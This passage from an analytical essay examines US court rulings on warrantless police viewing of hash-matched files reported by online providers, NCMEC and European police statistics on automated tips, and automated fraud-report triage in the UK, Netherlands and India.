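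Newsom applied the test from *Jacobsen* and asked whether it was virtually certain that Lee would learn nothing significant beyond what Google already knew. An investigator had testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody offered contrary evidence. The opinion also cites estimates from other cases, which range from a 99.99% probability that matching files are identical to a one in nine quintillion chance that they are not. These estimates almost certainly do not all measure the same thing, but even the most cautious is high. In *Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit relied on similar figures and added that people who compare two pictures by eye do not check them pixel by pixel.

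Courts on the other side have compared a hash to the labels in *Walter*. Newsom rejected the comparison because a label is somebody's description of the contents, whereas a computer calculates the hash from the file's own data. Newsom wrote that the hash "is the content". This is an overstatement, since the hash in Brillhart's case was probably only 32 characters long and nobody can turn it back into a picture. But the argument only requires the hash to identify the file, which it does very well.

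A second objection was that a provider learns much less from a match than an officer learns by looking at the file. Newsom answered that the scope of a private search depends on which items the private party examined, not on how closely. In an earlier Eleventh Circuit case, a federal agent could study a video that a private person had already watched, but needed a warrant for another video that the person had not watched.

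The Fifth Circuit had reached the same result in 2018 in *Reddick*, a case about Microsoft's matching software. It reasoned that opening a matched file merely confirms what the match already suggests, much as the chemical test in *Jacobsen* confirmed what the powder was.

All of these rulings depend on a person having seen the picture once. Newsom described matching as a way to spare one person from confirming what another had already concluded, and a footnote leaves open whether a private search must involve a human being at all. That question would arise for the grandfather's photograph in the invented case, because a classifier flagged it as new material and the match to an earlier viewing was missing. Police in Florida who opened it without a warrant could not safely rely on *Brillhart*.

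The Wisconsin Supreme Court sided with the Fifth and Sixth Circuits in *State v. Gasper* in January 2026. Snapchat had used PhotoDNA, a matching program, to flag a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account. Nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC viewed the video, according to a case digest by the State Bar of Wisconsin. A detective then watched it without a warrant, and police later obtained a warrant for Gasper's phone. The court held that the detective had stayed within the scope of Snapchat's private search. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) calls the decision narrow.

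At the hearing, Courthouse News reported, Justice Rebecca Bradley gave a practical reason for letting police look. Gasper's lawyer had raised the example of a sexual drawing of children from the *Peanuts* comic strip. Bradley replied that an officer who can open the file will see that it is only a cartoon, while an officer who cannot will get a warrant for somebody's house and search every laptop and drawer. A quick look can spare an innocent person that search, but police can also ask a judge for permission to open only the one file. Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed that the evidence against Gasper should be admissible but thought the majority had misapplied the doctrine and weakened the Fourth Amendment.

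A month later the same court decided *State v. Rauch Sharak*, in which an employee had viewed the files before the police did. Those facts are much closer to *Jacobsen*, because a person had already opened this user's own files and officers who looked again would only repeat that search. Even the circuits that require a warrant for unviewed files would let police open files like these without one.

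### Treating a file as a sealed envelope

In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Judges Thacker and King agreed that the evidence against Nico Lowers should stand. Thacker, writing for the Fourth Circuit's majority, held that the police had conducted an illegal search. King disagreed on that point and would have followed the Fifth and Sixth Circuits.

In September 2019 someone created a Google account, uploaded 156 files to it and abandoned it within half an hour. Google's software matched all of the files to known material. A Google employee opened 31 of them and confirmed that each appeared to be CSAM, and an NCMEC employee later opened the same 31. In May 2020 Google's report reached Jennifer Rider, a detective in Chesapeake, Virginia. Without a warrant, she opened at least three of the 125 files that nobody had viewed, although the report identified which files Google's employee had opened.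 Opening three of those 31 instead would only have repeated a search that a person had already made.

Thacker first found that the government had not proved that the matching worked. Prosecutors had told the trial judge that no hearing was necessary, so no witness explained how accurate Google's software was. The trial judge called it "exceedingly reliable" anyway, adopting the finding from other cases. The little evidence there was suggested otherwise, because a Google employee had sworn that the software finds "exact or very similar" images. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits make the government prove that the technology is reliable, whereas the Sixth Circuit in *Miller* put the burden on the defendant to prove that it was not.

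Thacker also held that a match can never substitute for viewing the file, so better evidence would not have changed the result. Thacker compared a digital file to a sealed envelope. Police who strongly suspect that an envelope contains something illegal may seize it, but they still need a warrant to open it. Fourth Amendment rights are also personal. Lowers could not have challenged a police search of the stranger's account in which Google first saw a picture, so Thacker reasoned that what Google saw there could not reduce his privacy in his own files. The Second Circuit in *Maher* (2024) and the Ninth Circuit in *Wilson* (2021) had said much the same. Newsom replied in *Brillhart* that an exact match connects the earlier viewing to the suspect personally, because it shows that the same file is now in his account.

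Thacker also pointed out that even with perfect matching, the employee who first viewed a picture may have misjudged it. In *United States v. Holmes*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit case, Facebook reported a match to apparent CSAM that did not meet the federal definition, and an FBI agent opened the two images in the report without a warrant. The odds that Newsom cites measure how rarely two different files share a hash, but not how often a reviewer puts a lawful picture on the list.

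The disagreement is over whether near certainty about a file's contents can substitute for someone having opened it. *Jacobsen* can support either answer. The Court relied on "virtual certainty", as Newsom emphasises, but that certainty came from workers who had opened the same parcel that the agent searched. Thacker's position seems stronger here, because police do not normally gain the right to open a closed container by being very sure of what is in it. It is also easier to apply, because an officer can check on the CyberTip whether someone opened the file, but can't easily tell how a provider's matching software works or whether a particular match was exact.

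### The Johnson case

In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld Stephen Johnson's conviction in *United States v. Johnson*, a case that began with nineteen reports that no person at Google or NCMEC had checked. Judge Pan, writing for the court, left the constitutional question open. Judge Randolph also voted to uphold the conviction, but he answered the question.

The reports listed about 220 files and stated that no Google employee had viewed them. Thomas Sullivan, the Washington detective who received the reports, opened three or four videos without a warrant. The appeals that Pan reviewed from other circuits had all concerned exact matches, but Google's CSAI Match also flags altered copies and partial matches. Johnson's videos could therefore have contained footage that nobody at Google had seen. Pan knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and declined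 to do so. Pan's opinion does not mention *Gasper*, which may be an exception because Microsoft designed PhotoDNA to recognise altered copies as well as identical ones.

An inexact match would be hard to defend even under Newsom's reasoning. If ten seconds of a ten-minute video match known material, an officer who watches the whole video sees more than nine minutes that no private party has examined. The outcome in a court that follows *Brillhart* could therefore depend on which program the provider ran, which might give prosecutors a reason to ask about the program, as one did in Johnson's case.

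Sullivan had already drafted a request to search Johnson's whole Google account when that prosecutor questioned him about Google's process. The prosecutor told him to seek a warrant for the files in the CyberTips first. Sullivan wrote a new affidavit, in which he admitted opening some of the files but left out what he had seen. The magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles warrants, found that the affidavit justified a search. But he refused to sign the warrant because he thought Google's earlier review of matching videos made one unnecessary. Sullivan then opened all the files and used them to get a warrant for the account. Evidence from the account led to a warrant for Johnson's home. Johnson received a 90-month sentence.

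In a separate opinion, Randolph argued that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the files, because Google had told its users that it might analyse their content, remove illegal material and report it. Randolph thought the lack of human review had no constitutional significance and compared Google's software to a drug-sniffing dog. Thacker had already rejected a similar comparison in *Lowers*. A dog's reaction can justify a warrant to open a closed container, but police can act on it immediately only in special cases, such as when a car might be driven away. Google had already copied Lowers's files and sent them to NCMEC, so they were not at risk of being lost.

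Randolph also warned that a warrant requirement could overwhelm investigators and judges, since online services sent NCMEC 21.1 million reports in 2025. Police would need fewer warrants than that, because they never open the files in many reports, and some reports contain files that an employee has viewed. Sullivan's second affidavit shows that police can establish grounds for a warrant without describing the pictures. Still, each application takes time from a detective, a prosecutor and a judge, which would add to the delays in a unit with a long backlog.

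### Why the evidence usually survives

When police carry out an illegal search, judges can exclude the evidence it produced and any further evidence it led to. The Supreme Court treats this exclusionary rule as a way to deter police misconduct, not as a right of the person whose privacy the police invaded, and has called it a "last resort". Three exceptions to the rule matter for unviewed files.

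Under the good faith exception, courts admit evidence from an illegal search if the police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, for instance because a judge had approved the search. Under the independent source doctrine, courts admit the evidence if the police later obtain it again lawfully, without relying on the illegal search. Under the attenuation doctrine, courts admit evidence if its connection to the illegal search is too remote, or if something, such as a voluntary confession, has broken that connection.

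Pan combined the first two. The court assumed that Sullivan had violated the Fourth Amendment by opening the first videos, but treated the magistrate judge's advice as an independent source of authority for opening them again. In the Supreme Court's main case on the independent source doctrine, the police had returned with a warrant. Sullivan had asked for a warrant but did not have one, and Pan saw no reason to punish him for a judge's mistake. The doctrine also requires that the illegal search did not prompt the request for a warrant. Pan found that it had not, because the prosecutor would have given the same advice whether or not Sullivan had already looked. However, Sullivan might never have taken the case to a prosecutor without first seeing what was in the videos.

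Thacker relied on attenuation. After opening the three files, Rider had obtained a warrant for the house linked to the upload. Police took ten devices from a couple with two children, aged 8 and 13, and found nothing illegal. The husband mentioned an older son, Nico Lowers, who had moved to North Carolina. When officers there contacted Lowers soon afterwards, he agreed to two interviews, let them search his phone and laptop, and eventually confessed. Prosecutors charged him over material from his new apartment, not the original 156 files. Thacker held that Lowers's voluntary acts had broken the link between the illegal search and this evidence, and that Rider's violation had not been flagrant. The majority ruled this way even though every warrant application in the case had included what Rider saw in the illegal search, a practice it said it did not condone.

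| Ruling | Court | Does opening an unviewed matched file require a warrant? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No | Admitted |
| *Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No | Admitted |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Excluded |
| *Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes | Admitted: good faith |
| *Gasper* (January 2026) | Supreme Court of Wisconsin | No | Admitted |
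| *Lowers* (March 2026) | Fourth Circuit | Yes | Admitted: attenuation |
| *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Eleventh Circuit | No | Admitted |
| *Johnson* (July 2026) | D.C. Circuit | Left open | Admitted: independent source and good faith |

Only one of these eight defendants, Wilson, got the evidence excluded. The eight are not a representative sample, since most cases are never appealed, but they show that a court can accept a defendant's argument about the search and still rule against the defendant.

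### What incentive remains for human review

These outcomes give providers little reason to have an employee view a file before reporting it. The Fourth Amendment does not bind providers, and US law has no counterpart to the EU rule that a person must confirm newly detected material in private messages before a provider reports it. In the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, an employee's review spares the police a warrant application, but the provider has to pay for that review. In the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh, the police don't need a warrant to open an exact match, whether or not an employee has viewed it. *Brillhart* gives companies a reason to be careful when they first add a picture to their database, because the government's case may depend on a witness who can explain how the company added it.

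The police have more reason to change their behaviour. Thacker excused Rider's mistake partly because nothing suggested that Rider had meant to evade the warrant requirement. *Lowers* did not help the defendant, but it may affect later cases. A detective in Virginia who opens an unviewed file today would find it harder to claim good faith, because the Fourth Circuit has now ruled that this is illegal. The Supreme Court has also said that recurring or systemic negligence can justify excluding evidence, which could apply to a unit that routinely opens such files.

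A warrant requirement does not guarantee that anyone will catch a wrong match. The magistrate judge in Johnson's case read an affidavit about how Google's system worked, without needing to see a video. Such a judge can ask whether the match was exact and whether a person ever viewed the original, but cannot tell whether the file is illegal. A police officer is still the first person to see it, after the warrant is issued.

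Excluding evidence also does nothing for people who are never prosecuted. If an officer illegally opens a lawful family photograph, sees the mistake and closes the case, there is no trial, and the family may never learn about the search. The couple whose devices police took in Chesapeake were not defendants either. People in their position can try to sue, but qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages, usually defeats such a claim unless the officer violated clearly established law. As long as courts disagree about whether police need a warrant, officers in places without a binding ruling can say that the law was unclear.

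### The petitions to the Supreme Court

Only the US Supreme Court can settle the disagreement for the whole country. In April 2026, Gasper's lawyers asked it to review the Wisconsin ruling (Riedel and Owens, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The state at first declined to respond, and the Court then asked it to, which suggests that at least one justice was interested (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin*).

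The State of Wisconsin's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) pointed out that the ruling was interlocutory, meaning it came before the case ended, and that the petition raised questions the Wisconsin court had not addressed. The state also argued that excluding the video would not affect the prosecution, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026). The Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability, an outside group, supported Gasper. Its *PPSA Amicus Brief* (2026) disputed that Snapchat's search had been private, an argument that would remove the basis for the doctrine.

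The justices scheduled the petition for their conference on 28 September 2026, and as of 3 September the docket showed no decision. In its *Order List* (2026) of 5 October, the U.S. Supreme Court sent several other cases back to lower courts for reconsideration in light of recent rulings, but not Gasper's. A refusal to hear the case would not endorse Wisconsin's view, because denying a petition does not decide the merits.

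A second petition raises a question that could make the dispute over matches irrelevant. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that Adam Blocker had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by accepting the service's terms. His lawyers argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) that the ruling conflicts with *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June. *Chatrie* concerned geofence warrants, which make technology companies hand over users' location data. The Court held that obtaining such data is a search, as Law360's *Justices Clarify Geofence Warrant Standards* reports, and that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with a phone.

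Randolph, who agrees with the Seventh Circuit about terms of service, distinguished *Chatrie* on the ground that phones generate location data automatically, whereas users choose to store illegal pictures. This assumes that the software correctly identified the pictures as illegal, but the grandfather also chose to store his photograph, which was lawful. Thacker answered the argument about terms of service by citing a hotel guest, who knows that the cleaner will come in and may report what is lying around, but does not expect the police to search the room without a warrant.

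If the Seventh Circuit's view prevails, police could open any file that a provider forwards under similar terms. It would no longer matter whether the match was exact, whether a classifier had flagged the file, or whether anyone had viewed it.

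## What records show about automated tips and fraud reports

The rulings on unviewed files concern reports that a detective chose to open. Many reports are never opened by a detective, and official counts are the main evidence of what happens to them. The largest set of counts comes from NCMEC, the US clearing house. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 21.3 million reports for the year, about 170,000 from members of the public and the rest from providers. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the reports.

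The providers' reports contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. Fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over the past 20 years. The totals are a poor guide to the number of offenders or victims because one person can be the subject of many reports and one picture can appear in thousands.

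NCMEC sorts the reports into two kinds. A referral contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. An informational report either lacks those details or concerns a viral picture that many people have already reported. For 2025, NCMEC lists more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the total by about two million. NCMEC does not explain the difference, so neither figure can safely be turned into a percentage.

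A report's label strongly affects whether anyone investigates it. NCMEC's policy site leaves informational reports out of its country figures because most jurisdictions "do not routinely review and investigate" them, according to Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Understanding differences in NCMEC's data*. A report can be labeled informational because the provider left out who uploaded the file, and that omission makes it unlikely that anyone will look for the uploader. By contrast, NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

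### How NCMEC divides the work between staff and software

NCMEC's analysts view suspected files and label them with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and details such as violence. They labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. When a labelled file turns up again, hash matching identifies it, so no analyst has to view it. This lets staff concentrate on new pictures, which are more likely to show a child who is still being abused.

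A rough calculation shows why NCMEC works this way. At 30 seconds a file, viewing all 61.8 million would take about 515,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working full time for a year. Viewing 14.6 million would take less than a quarter of that time.

NCMEC analysts review a picture or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list shared with companies. The list had more than 12.1 million entries at the end of 2025 and went to 78 providers. The annual report doesn't include how often the three reviews disagree, which would be more informative about reliability than the size of the list. The reviews also can't prevent a provider from matching its own files against the list too loosely.

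### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

More than 1.1 million of the reports in 2025 came from Amazon AI Services, and according to NCMEC they contained no actionable information. Amazon had collected data from outside sources, including the public web, to train AI models. It compared the files with a database of known CSAM and reported the matches.

An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon did not give the percentage. It was presumably using hashes that tolerate small changes, since an exact hash match has no threshold to loosen. The Star published the Bloomberg investigation as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*.

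Nobody who received Amazon's reports could check the files behind them. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies these reports, wrote to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) about them in January 2026. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts NCMEC's reply that Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes. A police officer can look at a wrongly reported family photograph and dismiss it, but can do nothing with a report that has no photograph attached. Human review would have been useful only inside Amazon, and Pfefferkorn thinks the sheer volume makes such review unlikely.

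NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons, and the public misunderstood the resulting reports for about six months. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and it later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Before Amazon's clarification, a press release for a US Senate bill had cited the article as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were spreading at an alarming rate.

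NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the roughly 1.5 million AI-related reports from 2025. Just over 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it with uploaded images and text prompts, and 145,000 concerned users who altered existing CSAM with AI tools. In 133,000 more, the provider did not give NCMEC enough information to determine how AI was used.

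Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for flooding the tip line, and NCMEC for an ambiguous form and for leaving a false impression uncorrected. It was awkward for NCMEC to demand an explanation, because Amazon helps fund it and has a seat on its board. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only the week before. In Bovens's terms, NCMEC could ask questions but could impose few consequences apart from bad publicity. Publicity may have worked. In its annual report, NCMEC lists Amazon AI Services among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough detail to locate the offence, but says the company's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

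### What police in three countries made of the tips

NCMEC's figures count the tips it received but don't show how police assessed them. The best police figures come from Germany, where staff at the federal police (BKA) review the tips that NCMEC sends. In 2024 they received 205,728 tips, of which 106,353, or 52%, were criminally relevant under German law, according to the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The government told parliament that 89,336 tips were relevant in 2023 (Bundestag, 2025), out of about 180,000.

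The proportion has hardly changed since. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day in June 2026, and that about half of them were not criminally relevant.

Irish figures are older and more detailed. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained them from the national police, the Garda. In 2020 the Garda received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC. It confirmed 852 as child abuse material and classed 471 as definitely not child abuse material. More than two thirds of the referrals fell into neither group. The Council also found that the Garda kept personal data on people it had cleared.

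Switzerland's federal police have said that about 80% of the machine-generated reports they received were not criminally relevant. Opponents of scanning often quote this figure, usually without the counts it is based on.

| Country | Tips from NCMEC | What the police counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | Criminally relevant under German law | 52% |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | Confirmed as child abuse material | 20% |
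| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | Confirmed as something else | 11% |
| Switzerland, early 2020s | Not stated | Not criminally relevant under Swiss law | About 80% |

These figures are not error rates for the software, because police can mark a tip as not criminal for several reasons. The gap between the Swiss and German figures therefore doesn't show that the software performs worse on Swiss tips, and neither 11% nor 80% measures its mistakes in Ireland. The grandfather's bath-time photograph is a software error. But a picture that a 17-year-old took and sent to a partner may well be illegal in the United States, so the provider was right to report it, even though German law exempts some consensual images that teenagers keep for themselves. Other tips contain a suspicious chat but no offence, or too little information for an officer to decide. None of the three countries publishes a breakdown that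 separates these cases.

Meister and Donata Vogtschmidt, the member of parliament who obtained the monthly figures, describe the German tips that were not criminally relevant as false reports. The term goes too far as a description of the software, but it is fairer to the effect on the people concerned, because a police officer has still looked at something private that broke no law.

The BKA's counts also leave out illegal files that a provider's tool overlooks, because those files generate no tips.

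Even relevant tips often produce no result. Heise's *Sexual abuse* reports that Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, said it had forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times from the 2024 tips. One case may combine many tips, so this figure doesn't show how many relevant tips police dropped. Münch also said that three quarters of leads identify a suspect, and that he expected this share to rise to 95% if internet companies had to keep IP address records for three months.

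The BKA also prioritizes cases, and it marked just under 15% of those it sent to the state of Lower Saxony in 2025 as priority, according to the Niedersächsisches Innenministerium's *Cybercrime und Kinderpornografie in Niedersachsen 2025*. The grounds include earlier entries in the police database and signs that the suspect filmed the material. Prioritizing suspects with earlier entries is reasonable, but it means that cases against first offenders wait longer.

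### When the scanning law lapsed

The EU's scanning exemption lapsed from April to July 2026, which looked like a natural experiment. The BKA had warned that tips would fall drastically, but they fell only slightly. The BKA said that the number of tips regularly fluctuates and that it could not establish a connection between the decline and the lapse. Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary.

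The figures are weak evidence of what would happen if scanning stopped, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning and relied on other legal grounds. The figures show what happens when the exemption ends but the largest companies keep scanning.

The rule that a person must confirm newly detected material lapsed at the same time. About half the tips were still irrelevant in June, so the lapse made no obvious difference. But companies may have kept checking out of habit, and the rule had only covered some of the reports.

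### An automated error by the police

Some wrong accusations start with the police and never appear in tip statistics. In 2025 the BKA told Flokinet, a hosting company, that its servers held criminal material and urged it to remove two videos as soon as possible. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer at work on a film score, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. Flokinet hosted neither video. It had run an alternative viewer for YouTube, but the viewer had been out of order for half a year.

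*BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA automatically collects links from the large amounts of data it seizes from criminal platforms, then asks hosting companies to delete the content. The BKA acknowledged that links to lawful content can get through in individual cases. Flokinet objected to the request within two hours and heard nothing for more than a day. Somebody watched the videos only after Flokinet had complained and Meister had sent questions to the press office on the Tuesday. The BKA withdrew the request on the Thursday.

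Staff at hotlines such as those in the INHOPE network check other German tips before they reach the BKA, forwarding a complaint from the public only if they judge that it concerns a crime. The Bundestag's *49.231 Hinweise auf kinderpornografische Inhalte in 2025* (2026) reports that the hotlines and the BKA recorded 49,231 tips in 2025, up from 31,536 in 2024. These tips are counted separately from the NCMEC tips, and adding the two together would mix checked reports with unchecked ones.

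### "Junk" tips and the law behind them

American investigators have been blunter than the BKA. In February 2026, at the trial of New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, investigators testified that many of the tips they received from the company were "junk", and state officials also called many of them "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, replied in March that federal reporting law was to blame when the company sent too many potentially useless tips.

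Sinha has a point about incentives. A provider can be fined for knowingly failing to report but faces no comparable penalty for reporting too much, so a cautious company reports doubtful cases too. The REPORT Act of 2024 also expanded what providers must report, adding child sex trafficking and online enticement to CSAM. Providers sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Enticement reports reached 1.4 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 total.

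Those two categories still make up only about 7% of all reports. The law also does not stop a company from looking at a file before reporting it, or from filling in the form properly. It explains why Meta would report a borderline picture, but not why the report should be hard to use. Investigators use "junk" to mean any tip that leads nowhere, including lawful pictures, old viral videos and real offences with no traceable suspect. Nobody at the trial appears to have given a figure for each type.

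New Mexico won its case against Meta, and the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports a total of $942 million and five years of court supervision. The claims concerned deceptive statements about safety and the design of Meta's products, so the judgment does not settle whether the tips were good.

### Stanford's study and what has changed since

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed people at platforms, NCMEC and law enforcement agencies for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Their central finding was that officers had more reports than they could investigate and could not easily tell which ones mattered. Two reports might look alike, each with one uploaded picture and one account name, but only one would lead to someone who was abusing a child. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest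 ranged from about 5% to 8%.

Much of the difficulty came from forms that providers had filled in badly. According to a Techdirt article on the study, the form lets a company mark which files someone has viewed and which were publicly available. In some US courts, whether someone has viewed a file determines whether police need a warrant. If a company leaves that box empty, a detective can lose a day's work even if an employee did look at the file.

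*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of the transparency data that companies and NCMEC publish, disputes the common claim that CSAM online has increased dramatically. It agrees that the number of reports was close to overwhelming NCMEC. Reports can rise without an increase in CSAM when a company starts scanning, lowers its reporting threshold or reports the same viral video many times.

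The largest change since then is in how NCMEC counts reports. In 2024 it introduced "bundling", which lets a provider combine related reports, typically about one viral picture, into one. The annual total fell from about 36 million in 2023 to about 20.5 million in 2024. Bundling helped to reduce the volume, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, so the drop partly reflects the new counting method and is not evidence of an equal fall in crime.

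NCMEC has also begun replacing its reporting systems, a project that will take several years and should allow more detailed reports. Its staff warned Pfefferkorn that a better form only helps if companies choose to fill it in. In 2025 more than 10% of the industry's reports still lacked the information needed to establish where the offence took place.

### How far human review can correct the flags

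When illegal files are rare, most of the files flagged by even an accurate tool can be lawful. Official counts cannot show how much human review improves on this, because they start with the reports rather than the files scanned. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider scans a billion files, of which 10,000 are illegal, with a tool that finds 90% of the illegal files and wrongly flags 0.01% of the lawful ones. Before any human review, the tool would correctly flag 9,000 files and wrongly flag about 100,000.

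The tool flags 9,000 illegal files and about 100,000 lawful ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct.

Now the provider has people look at every flagged file, and they judge 95% of the illegal files and 95% of the lawful ones correctly. They confirm 8,550 illegal files and wrongly confirm about 5,000 lawful ones, so 63% of the reports the provider sends are correct. The review keeps about 95,000 lawful files from being reported, but it also misses 450 illegal ones. At 30 seconds a file, it takes about 900 hours, or a little over five months of one person's work, which isn't much for a company that scans a billion files.

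| Stage | Illegal files flagged | Lawful files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| After one reviewer | 8,550 | 5,000 | 63% |
| After a second, independent reviewer | 8,120 | 250 | 97% |

The second reviewer needs only about 113 more hours, because fewer files are left, but misses another 430 illegal files. The 97% figure also depends on the two reviewers making unrelated mistakes, and a picture of a young-looking adult that misled the first reviewer may well mislead the second.

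The assumption that reviewers judge the file and ignore the label is more worrying. If the tool's flag sways them so that they reject only 70% of the lawful files, about 30,000 wrong reports get through, and the share of reports that are correct after one review falls from 63% to 22%. The reviewers would still look just as good at confirming illegal files, so a manager who checked only those files would not notice the problem.

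The share of correct flags also depends on how common illegal files are on the service being scanned. If they were ten times as common, 47% of the flags would be correct before human review. The German figure of 52% could therefore come from a mediocre tool on a service with many offenders or a very good tool on a service with few. Some of those tips will also have passed human review at the provider, but the BKA's totals do not separate these from the rest.

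### Scoring fraud reports in the United Kingdom

With fraud, software more often determines which victims get attention. For years, the City of London Police ran Action Fraud, a national service where people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland reported fraud. The reports went to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, part of the same force. The bureau's software linked reports that shared details such as a bank account or phone number and scored them on how promising they looked. Staff reviewed the higher-scoring reports and sent cases with workable leads to local police.

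Two people might each lose £9,000 to a fake investment. One has kept the fraudster's bank details, which appear in thirty other reports. The other remembers only a first name and a website that has gone offline. The software will score the first report higher, and a human analyst would probably choose it too. But the second victim may be older, more confused and in greater need of help, and a score built to find solvable cases does not measure these things unless somebody adds them.

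A high score did not guarantee an investigation. In *Fraud: Time to Choose* (2019), the police inspectorate for England and Wales described one force that had closed 96% of the cases it received from the bureau without investigating them. It is hard to blame the scoring for those closures, because people made the decisions after a computer and other people had picked the cases as worth pursuing.

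Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025 and formally launched in January 2026. The City of London Police run it, as they did Action Fraud. Victims get a simpler online form and can receive updates on their report. Newer software is supposed to link reports faster and pass information to police forces and banks sooner. The service also helps the police get fraudulent websites, phone numbers and bank accounts shut down, which can protect other people even if no detective takes the case.

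A national service still collects reports and decides which ones to send on, and a local force still decides whether to investigate. Faster links will help a victim who kept the bank details more than one whose case involves a website that has vanished. A count of reports received or accounts closed would not show this difference.

### The Dutch intake system

In the Netherlands, the police use software before anyone files a report. They receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about online trade fraud, such as a marketplace seller who takes the money and sends nothing. Many complaints instead describe a late parcel or a broken product, which is a matter for the civil courts. The police worked with researchers, including Floris Bex and Daphne Odekerken, on a system to sort these cases. Complainants answer the system's questions, and it advises them whether to file a report.

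One part of the system extracts facts from the complainant's account, such as that the buyer paid and nothing arrived. Another applies explicit rules about what makes a case look like fraud. Paying and receiving nothing is not enough by itself, since the seller may just be slow, but a false name or a copied website suggests deception. The system keeps asking questions until no further answer could change its conclusion, then gives its advice.

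Because people wrote the rules, the police can trace a piece of advice back to the rule and the answers that produced it, which is an advantage over a classifier that returns only a score such as 0.91. Tracing the advice does not help if the first step extracted the wrong facts from the victim's account. For example, if a buyer writes that "the parcel came but it was full of sand", a careless extraction could record that the goods arrived and turn a fraud into a complaint about quality.

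The advice is not binding. Complainants can still file a report after receiving an automated message on a police website that their case is probably not fraud, but how many do so is a separate question. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments that explaining such a recommendation increased people's trust in it. That helps if the recommendation is right, but a clear explanation of a wrong one may make a victim more likely to give up on reporting.

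### Account freezes in India

India's system acts on a fraud complaint first and checks the details later. A victim of online fraud calls the helpline 1930 or files a complaint on the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal. The system alerts the victim's bank, which traces the money and places a hold on it. If the money has already moved, the alert goes to the next bank, and so on. Speed is essential because fraudsters empty accounts within hours. By late 2025, the government credited the system with saving more than 70 billion rupees across about 2.3 million complaints.

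The chain of transfers can continue past the fraudster. Suppose a thief spends 5,000 stolen rupees on a phone in a small shop. The bank may freeze the shopkeeper's whole account, including money for rent and wages, because some of the stolen money went there. The tracing was correct, but treating everyone who received the money as a suspect is a mistake. The government's total for money on hold does not show how much belonged to people like the shopkeeper.

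To get the account released, the shopkeeper may have to persuade a police officer in another state. The bank says it is following police instructions, and the officer may only have passed on a complaint. Courts have tried to limit the damage. In 2023, for example, the High Court of Kerala told banks to freeze only the disputed amount. In January 2026 the home ministry approved a procedure under which banks must lift a hold after 90 days if no court or other authority has ordered the money's return.

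### Who reviews a decision not to investigate

Decisions to do nothing are much harder to challenge than account freezes. A shopkeeper whose account is frozen knows about it, has a strong reason to complain, and can go to court.

In England and Wales, victims have a right to ask for a review when the police decide not to prosecute, but the police scheme generally applies only once officers have identified and interviewed a suspect. If a low score keeps a fraud report from reaching a detective, there is no suspect, so the scheme does not cover it. The victim can make an ordinary complaint or seek judicial review, but judicial review costs more than most victims lost and rarely succeeds, because judges give the police wide freedom to decide how to use their time.

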